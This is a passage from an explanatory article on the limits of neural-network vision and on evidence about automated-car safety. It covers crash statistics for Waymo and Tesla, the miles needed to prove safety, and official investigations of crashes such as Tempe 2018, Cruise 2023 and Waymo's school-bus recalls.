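In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that such failures are built into the method. He wrote that networks do well on cases between their training examples but poorly on cases beyond them. They can't tell causes from correlations, and they rely on the world staying much as it was during training. He wanted to keep networks but combine them with explicit rules and symbols.

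In an example from his work in the 1990s, a network learns to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1011, it answers 1010, whereas a person who understood the task would answer 1011. The last digit was 0 in every training example, so the network never learned to output a 1 there. Training on more even numbers wouldn't help, but adding a few odd ones would. So would a design that applied the same copying rule to every digit, as a convolutional network applies the same filter at every position.

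Computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that methods that make good use of growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods with built-in human knowledge, and computer vision was one of his examples. By this argument, a model that fails in fog was trained on too few foggy images. Marcus had already accepted part of this, writing that with infinite data and computing there might be little need for any other technique.

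The prediction that scale would help has held up well on photographs. On ObjectNet, ResNet-101 scored 33% and CLIP 72%, and in 2025 Meta's Perception Encoder, trained on billions of captioned pictures, reached 88.2%, all without explicit rules. Perception Encoder scored lower on ImageNet, at 85.4%, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because ObjectNet has fewer categories to choose from. The gains on ObjectNet suggest that the software engineer François Chollet, whom Marcus quoted, was wrong to think that deep learning for vision had reached diminishing returns in 2016 and 2017.

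Marcus's prediction about cases beyond the training data has held up better. CLIP, for example, is weak on styles missing from its training. In 2025, An Vo and colleagues gave leading vision-language models altered pictures of familiar things, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models handled the normal versions well but counted correctly in only 17% of the altered pictures on average, usually giving the normal object's number. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, so the models were partly relying on the setting to infer the expected answer. These models date from early 2025, and their successors may do better.

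The stronger claims on both sides have held up less well. Larger datasets have fixed many particular failures, but models still tend to fail on what the datasets leave out, and the largest gains in robustness have not required the rules and symbols that Marcus proposed. For driving, much therefore depends on how quickly cars stop meeting new situations. A method published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1953 gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next object is of a kind not yet recorded. It divides the number of kinds recorded exactly once by the total number of objects recorded. If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual objects and 800 kinds appear only once, the next unusual object has about an 8% chance of being a new kind. The estimate assumes that the cars keep driving in the same places and conditions, so a fleet that moves to a new country has to start counting again.

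## Crash statistics from vehicles on public roads

A vision system that fails a test on unusual images may not cause a crash, because the car might brake for an object it can't classify, or a person might take over in time. Crash records from public roads reflect the combined performance of the vision system, the rest of the car and the driver, but crashes are rare, and a record is hard to interpret without knowing whether a person or the system was driving.

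### Assistance and automation

Driver assistance requires a person to supervise the car, while automated driving does not, as long as certain conditions hold. The usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineering association. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. A Level 3 car can drive without constant supervision in some conditions, but a person must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no supervision within its limits, such as the streets of one city. Level 5 would cover all conditions, and no such car exists, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an article from the research institute of American car insurers.

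Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Level 2, although it can handle junctions, city streets and motorways. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety report for European regulators, explains that the level describes who is responsible for watching the road, not how capable the technology is. A crash rate for FSD therefore measures the software and the supervising driver together.

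### How many miles are enough?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to go to show that it is at least as safe as people. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, or $F = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ per mile. A fleet with the same death rate would cover $n$ miles without a death with probability $(1-F)^n$. For 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, this probability must fall to 5%:

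$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

Human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, and would have none only one time in 20. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. Even a fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have at least one death, and so fail the test, about 45% of the time. After one death, the distance required rises to about 435 million miles.

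Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to measure a rate precisely, or to show that it is 20% lower than the human one:

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than people's, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
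| A rate 20% lower than people's (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

By 2015, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles in six years. The benchmark for human driving changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and it includes motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the overall rate.

Waymo has since driven the 275 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* gives a total of 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, and Waymo reports driving over 4 million miles a week, so its cars passed 275 million within days. Those miles included a fatal crash. *Data*, a newspaper article on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a federal report that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him. Waymo's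 car may have done nothing wrong, but the death still counts in a comparison with human drivers, because the human death rate also includes people who died in crashes that a driver did nothing to cause. Clubic notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

Tesla owners had driven much further with FSD, more than 16 billion kilometres (about 10 billion miles) by October 2026, according to *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026), a Russian news article. However, a person supervised all of that driving.

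Mileage totals also combine many versions of the software, and the early miles are weak evidence about the current version. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, a researcher objected that nobody would develop such a car without other evidence that it was safe. It is therefore more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. But the answer depends heavily on that earlier confidence, and the researcher accepted that strong claims remain hard to prove.

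### Disengagements

A disengagement occurs when a test car's automated mode switches off or the test driver takes over. Rules that California introduced in 2014 required companies testing cars with a person at the wheel to report disengagements every year. Newspapers often ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement.

The number of disengagements per mile depends on much more than the software. A company that tests in a busy city centre and tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt could have better software and still record ten times as many disengagements per mile as one that repeats an easy suburban route and tells its drivers to wait. A simple count also treats takeovers that prevented a crash the same as unnecessary ones, although Kalra and Paddock explain that developers can analyse afterwards what the car would have done without the driver. A company can also improve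 its score by telling its drivers to intervene less, which makes testing more dangerous.

The reports also left out much of the driving. EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) contrasts Waymo's more than 13 million test miles in California with Tesla's 562 since 2016. FSD counts as driver assistance, so takeovers by Tesla owners don't appear in the reports. Disengagements are more useful for tracking one system on similar roads, as Nvidia did with PilotNet.

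### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo regularly compares its driverless cars with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. It counts crashes regardless of fault. These are the results for 220.6 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta, up to March 2026:

| Crashes with | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
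|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 50 | 3 | 94% | 83% to 99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 371 | 66 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Any reported injury | 863 | 156 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals are based on the number of Waymo crashes and don't account for error in the human benchmark. By the end of June, the reduction was 95% for serious crashes and still 82% for all injury crashes.

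Nearly half of the reduction in injury crashes came at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 13 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 340 expected. In front-to-rear collisions, where a car can be hit from behind even when it is driven carefully, they had 73, compared with 139 expected.

Waymo's own researchers did this work and have published their methods in peer-reviewed articles, including a 2025 comparison by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues that covered 56.7 million miles. They estimate the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. They then give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile.

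People also fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to police, according to a federal study, so Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.7 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.9, and Waymo's reduction would be 73% instead of 82%. The airbag comparison has no such correction and still shows an 82% reduction, so underreporting can't explain most of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

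The choice of benchmark strongly affects the comparison between cities. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in San Francisco and 62% fewer in Los Angeles. Its own rates in the two cities are fairly close, at 0.70 and 0.91 per million miles, but the human benchmarks are 7.25 and 2.42.

Waymo's adjustments don't cover the time of day, and its five areas have almost no snow. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) also cites critics who argue that comparing new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old cars mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re tried to address this by comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those for the newest human-driven cars. They found about 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo over 25.3 million miles, which suggests that the age of the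 other cars explains little of the difference.

### An independent check

In July 2026 IIHS published its own comparison. Since 2021 companies have had to report crashes involving automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. Until the rules changed in 2025, these reports included incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside at a car park entrance. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it causes an injury or more than about $1,000 of damage.

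The institute's researchers therefore removed duplicates and irrelevant cases, then judged whether an ordinary driver would have reported each remaining crash. They judged that only 22% of 736 crashes qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. Chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes alone gives a range of about 60% to 76% for that reduction. Injury crashes were reduced by 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

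The results for separate cities were less consistent. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the data covered few miles. The analysis was independent, but the crash reports and mileage came from Waymo. The analysis also covers less than a fifth of the miles Waymo had driven by June 2026, so it supports the newer results but doesn't verify them.

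The institute couldn't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because companies have to report their crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo provided the necessary mileage. David Harkey, the institute's president, warned that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

### Tesla's supervised driving

Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports that Tesla recorded 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles of supervised driving in the United States and Canada. That is one every 5.3 million miles, with a statistical uncertainty of about 7%. Tesla advertises seven times fewer major collisions than average.

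Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who studies the safety of automated cars, calls such claims "marketing puffery". In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, he points out that the cars in the American average are more than 12 years old. Tesla has also compared FSD with its own cars driven by people with features such as automatic braking switched on. In *Article 39*, it reports 69% fewer major collisions with FSD on main roads, 50% fewer on smaller urban roads and 40% fewer on local streets. Seven times fewer collisions would be a reduction of 86%, so FSD's advantage is much smaller when the cars are similar.

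Crash rates should be compared separately for each type of road, because software can appear safer than people if it drives on a different mix of roads. Suppose both have 0.1 major crashes per million miles on motorways and 0.5 elsewhere. If software does 64% of its driving on motorways and people do 30%, the overall rates are 0.244 for software and 0.38 for people. The software appears 36% safer, although it is only as safe as people on each type of road. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in a year.

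Tesla acknowledges that its comparison doesn't account for weather, traffic, time of day or how difficult the road is. Drivers may also use FSD mainly when driving is easy. Tesla therefore describes the results as associations, not as proof that FSD caused the lower rates.

Driver intervention is the biggest obstacle to judging the software. If the software made one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and drivers corrected 99.8% of these mistakes, the cars would crash once every 5 million miles, close to Tesla's published rate. The crash rate would be the same if the software made one such mistake every million miles and drivers corrected only 80%. Without a driver, the first system would crash a hundred times as often as the second.

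Tesla replies that driver monitoring and the driver's ability to take over are part of the design, and that judging FSD on its manoeuvres alone would misrepresent it. This is reasonable for a product that requires supervision, but it makes the supervised record poor evidence for driverless use. O'Kane (2025), in *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, reports that Tesla includes crashes that happen just after FSD disengages. A last-second takeover therefore does not remove a crash from the record. But if a driver takes over well before a difficult junction, the risk at that junction is counted in the manually driven miles.

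The two companies also define serious crashes differently. Tesla mainly counts airbag deployments, while Waymo also counts any reported injury. A car can injure a pedestrian without setting off an airbag, so Tesla's measure can miss crashes that injure people outside the car.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car as a monitor, and began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. The company's first robotaxi safety report covers 3.1 million driverless miles up to 18 October. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*, about two thirds of those miles were in Austin, and only 113,000 were in rain. Tesla reported no injuries, no deployed airbags and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimated that human drivers would have had 9.1 crashes with injuries and 4.1 with a deployed airbag over the same distance.

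A fleet expected to have 9.1 injury crashes would have none only about one time in 9,000. The benchmark doesn't look inflated, since it works out to 2.9 per million miles, slightly below Waymo's 3.35 for human drivers in Austin. But the claim of zero injuries conflicts with a federal record. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces an NHTSA entry from September 2026 in which a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole and a passenger reported seeking medical care. Tesla may not have considered this a crash. Even with one injury, the total would be well below 9.1.

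Tesla's robotaxis have too short a record to show whether they are safer than Waymo's. A fleet with Waymo's rate of 0.71 injury crashes per million miles would average 2.2 in 3.1 million miles, and would have none about 11% of the time. Tesla expected human drivers to have little more than half a collision with pedestrians and cyclists, so its having none is no evidence of greater safety.

Counting minor crashes makes automated vehicles compare less favourably with human drivers, but the comparison is often unfair. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs reports nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles during 2025, or one every 55,000 miles, against one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers. The Tesla count includes minor contacts that people would rarely report to the police.

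By the end of September 2026, the federal data listed 43 robotaxi crashes, of which 24 involved driverless cars, according to Motorhead. Those cars had driven nearly 2 million miles. At the rate in the insurers' study, human drivers would have about eight crashes serious enough to report to the police over that distance. Whether Tesla's driverless cars did better or worse than human drivers depends on how many of the 24 crashes were that serious. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* gives a median speed of 1.6 kilometres an hour for the 43 crashes, which suggests that many were minor.

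In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI claimed "zero notable incidents" in more than 380,000 driverless miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The company attributed crashes to other road users hitting its stationary cars. That can't be true of every later crash, because remote operators were driving in some of them.

### What else affects a fleet's record

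Motorhead found five reports in which a Tesla employee was driving the robotaxi remotely when it crashed. In four of them, the car had stopped or couldn't continue before the employee took over. Tesla still reported its automated system as engaged in all five crashes. Motorhead found no mention of remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* explains that remote staff at other companies typically advise the software without driving the car. Both arrangements can get a car out of a situation that its neural network can't handle, and crash statistics don't include the cases where this prevents a crash.

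Sensors also affect crash rates. Waymo's cars have radar and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, while Tesla relies mainly on eight cameras. If a camera network misses a pedestrian in the dark, lidar may still detect that something is in the way. Detailed maps can show where to expect a junction or traffic light that the cameras can't see clearly. A car whose planning rules make it slow down near parked vehicles has more time to recover from a recognition error. A robotaxi company can also keep its cars off motorways or stop the service in bad weather.

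Waymo's and Tesla's fleets differ in their sensors, software, cities and use of remote staff, so comparing their crash statistics does not test lidar against cameras or one neural network against another. Isolating the network's contribution would take an experiment like the ablations on AlexNet, such as running two networks on the same recorded journeys with the rest of the system unchanged.

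## Crash investigations and recalls

Crash statistics show how often failures happen, but not why. For a small number of crashes, official investigators have worked out what the software recorded and what the people in the car were doing. Their reports allow separate examination of four parts of driving: perception, which finds and labels objects; prediction, which estimates where they will go; planning, which chooses the car's path and speed; and, in many cars, supervision by a person.

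Two American agencies do most of this work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and names a probable cause, but it can only recommend changes. NHTSA looks for safety defects and can order a recall. For software, a recall usually means an update rather than a visit to a garage.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk, but street lights lit the road. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. This timeline is from the car's own log, as published in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

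| Seconds before impact | Label given to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown object | switches between standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
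| 2.5 | bicycle | riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, directly ahead |

The car detected the woman early enough to stop. At 5.6 seconds before impact, it was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph, and even with the software's limits on hard braking it could have stopped in about 40 metres. But the perception software never labelled her a pedestrian, and whenever her label changed, it discarded her earlier positions. Speed and direction can't be calculated from a single position, so the software predicted that she would stay where she was. If a label lasted a few tenths of a second, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do.

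She was walking steadily across the road and covered roughly nine metres between the first detection and the impact. A straight line through two of her positions a second apart would have led into the car's lane. The software could therefore have predicted her path without knowing what she was, and the wrong labels did harm mainly by erasing the record of her movement. Uber had also not designed the software to account for the possibility that a pedestrian might intend to cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from observed movement, and only while the label stayed "pedestrian".

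At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. To prevent false alarms from causing needless hard braking, Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause in which the car neither braked for the emergency nor warned the operator. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

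The pause mattered less than the four seconds lost to bad prediction. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that the car would still have crashed without the pause. It was about 22 metres away when the emergency began. The software could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, up to a maximum of 7, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. Braking immediately within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, immediate braking would have reduced it to about 23 mph.

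The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so real results could have been worse. But when a British test centre re-created the crash with a dummy, the standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed greatly.

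The operator could have prevented the crash too. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. A police officer who drove the same car there at the same hour could see a stand-in for the pedestrian from about 194 metres, although the dashboard video makes the road look very dark and shows the pedestrian for only two seconds.

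Uber had made this kind of inattention more likely. In autumn 2017 it reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the cabin videos. When it did check, it found 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. The operator in Tempe had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, and the NTSB describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of becoming complacent about automation. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. That ranking is debatable because, although an attentive operator would probably have saved the pedestrian, Uber employed operators because it expected the software to make mistakes.

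After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's movement history when its label changed, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and remove the pause. It also left Volvo's braking on and put a second person back in the car. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original impact. But its engineers had already studied this crash, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different crash.

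### Williston and Mountain View

Tesla's Autopilot, an older Level 2 system than Full Self-Driving, was in use in three fatal crashes that involved simpler failures. On 7 May 2016, near Williston in Florida, a Model S hit the trailer of a lorry that was turning across its path. According to Habib's report for NHTSA, *Investigation PE 16-007*, the car gave no warning, and neither the car nor the driver braked. The driver died. Tesla said that the white side of the trailer had not stood out against the bright sky. NHTSA closed the case without finding a defect, because automatic braking systems of that time were designed to prevent rear-end collisions and were not expected to handle crossing traffic.

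The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) attributes the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's overreliance on automation. The car had registered his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. Tesla also let drivers use Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic, for which it was not designed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a crash almost three years after the first, in Delray Beach, also in Florida, in which a Tesla hit another crossing trailer and the Tesla's driver died.

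The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) covers a crash in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018, in which a Model X steered out of its lane into the paved triangle in front of a motorway exit. There was no longer a car ahead, so the cruise control accelerated towards its set speed of 75 mph, and the car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The car gave no warning, and the driver, who was probably playing a game on his phone, did not react. A cushion in front of the barrier would have absorbed some of the impact, but an earlier crash had crushed it and the state had not yet repaired it.

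In all these crashes, the driver failed to correct an error that would have been obvious to someone watching. Tesla checked attention mainly by measuring whether the driver applied force to the steering wheel, which a person can do while looking at a phone. In December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen these checks. NHTSA opened a review of that remedy a few months later because crashes had continued.

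### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her at about 19 mph and stopped. It then pulled towards the kerb with her trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car. Moving out of traffic is sensible after a minor collision of that kind. A camera had recorded the woman's legs, but the software neither classified nor tracked them once she was on the ground. An attentive human driver might also have hit her, but would have known that something serious had happened and would probably have checked before driving on.

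Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month and changed the software so that the cars would stay stopped after such a collision. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, in part because officials said the company had misled them about what happened after the first impact. No operator was in the car to stop it from moving, and a crash record that gave only the speed of the first impact would have left out the part of the accident caused entirely by the software.

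### When nothing is broken

Uber's system reported no faulty sensor in Tempe, and investigators did not trace the other crashes to a broken part. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic safety in cars, covers malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a program that doesn't meet its specification. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a system that works as designed but whose design isn't good enough for the situation. Its subject is usually called SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality".

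The standard uses "functional insufficiency" for a weakness in the design and "triggering condition" for the circumstance that exposes it. In Tempe, discarding an object's movement history was an insufficiency, and a person whose label kept changing was a triggering condition. The standard also covers misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

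Engineers who follow ISO 21448 sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They reduce known hazards by improving the system or restricting its use, for example by keeping it off roads with crossing traffic. They search for unknown hazards with simulations, test driving and reports from cars in use, but searching can't prove that the list is complete. The standard doesn't set a universal level of acceptable risk, so each manufacturer has to choose and justify its own.

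### Tesla in poor visibility and at red lights

In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating crashes in which Teslas were using FSD in poor visibility caused by conditions such as glare, fog or airborne dust. Tesla began removing radar from its system in 2021, so FSD relies on cameras. The software is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

By March 2026 the investigation covered nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes under review the software either didn't detect the problem or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's records revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Limitations in how Tesla labels its data may have left some crashes out of the count.

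Tesla started developing an update in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting that crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine cases. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the investigation to its next stage, an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. This stage typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

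The case was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA demanded more documents. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency wrote that the drivers may not have known that FSD could no longer see properly, or that they were responsible for intervening. It also asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considered relevant to what the company knew about the limits of cameras. If the software's perception fails and the warning arrives too late, the driver's supervision also suffers, because the driver can see the fog but cannot tell how much of the road the software no longer detects.

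NHTSA announced a separate investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas in *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covering violations that include driving through red lights. According to Carrier Management (2025), the investigation began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reports, a Tesla approached a red light, continued into the junction and crashed. The count later rose to at least 80 violations, according to *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla’s FSD after 80 traffic-law violations*, published by the Russian car site 32cars.ru. The case was still open in March 2026. Because the same crash can result from failing to detect a red light or failing to respond to it correctly, NHTSA is examining both, as it told Tesla in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025).

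### Waymo and school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to prediction and planning rather than a failure to see the bus. The cars had long had a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and needing to move on.

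Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Austin's school district had counted 19 school bus violations and Atlanta's had counted six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In one of the Austin cases, a student was crossing the street.

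The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote employee whether the bus had active signals. The employee wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The Waymo car had been the first to stop, and five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The November update could not have prevented the Waymo car's violation, because the error came from a person in another state.

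On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total number of incidents is not public.

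Without that total, it is hard to tell how well the update worked. The first known incident was on 22 September 2025, only eight weeks before Waymo completed the update, and NHTSA's count may cover a much longer period afterwards. If there were 20 incidents in those eight weeks and 21 in the next 40, most would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen by almost 80%. The remedy was incomplete, since incidents continued after the update. The NTSB's investigation was also still open in March.

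Other Waymo cases from 2026 involve different hazards. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child* (2026) reports that Waymo cars entered closed construction zones at least 13 times within five weeks, which led to another recall of more than 3,000 vehicles. In San Antonio, a car detected that the water on a flooded road might be too deep but slowed down instead of stopping. NHTSA is also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica at about 17 mph, causing minor injuries. The child had stepped out from a line of cars, so the question is whether the car should already have been driving more slowly.

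### Laboratory weaknesses on real roads

Laboratory tests and road crashes match most clearly in poor visibility. Networks lose accuracy on foggy, dark or degraded images, and NHTSA's FSD investigation concerns similar conditions, though the agency has not yet reached a final conclusion.

The crashes probably also reflect networks' difficulty with unusual appearance, since networks do worse on objects at odd angles and on things that fit none of their labels. A trailer seen from the side, a woman walking beside a bicycle and a person lying under a car are all rarer in traffic than the backs of cars and people on pavements. But the resemblance doesn't establish the cause, because no one tested these systems on the same scenes with one feature changed at a time. Most of the labels in Tempe came from lidar, so tests on photographs apply to that crash only indirectly.

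Other causes involve faults that image tests do not measure. A perfect score on ImageNet would not have made Uber's software keep the pedestrian's movement history, removed the one-second pause, or stopped a Waymo car's software from determining that the car was in a bus's way. Uber's case is unusually clear because its software recorded each label and predicted path separately. An end-to-end network has no such hand-built steps, so investigators may find it harder to locate the error.

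None of these investigations found a deliberate attack on perception, such as a sticker designed to make a network misread a sign. A subtle attack might escape notice if nobody looked for it, but in most cases investigators found an adequate explanation without one. Protesters in San Francisco used a cruder method in 2023, immobilising robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to a separate cybersecurity standard. On the evidence so far, engineers should spend more time on ordinary fog than on adversarial stickers, although that could change if attacks became profitable.

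### Why the cases give no failure rate

An investigation can show that a failure is possible and how it happened, but not how often it happens, because the cases are not a random sample of driving. The NTSB selects crashes it expects to learn from, while NHTSA depends on complaints, news reports and what companies tell it. School buses in Austin carry cameras that record passing cars, so a Waymo car that illegally passes a stopped one is much more likely to come to investigators' attention than one that makes an equally dangerous mistake on an empty street. Drivers also correct many errors that investigators never learn about.

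Even with a complete count of crashes in poor visibility, calculating a crash rate would require the number of miles driven in those conditions. Suppose that FSD had nine such crashes over four billion total miles. If 2% of those miles were in glare, fog or dust, there was one crash every 9 million miles of difficult driving. If only 0.1% were, there was one every 440,000 miles, a rate twenty times as high. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not in each kind of weather. A fair comparison would also need the crash rate of human drivers in the same conditions.
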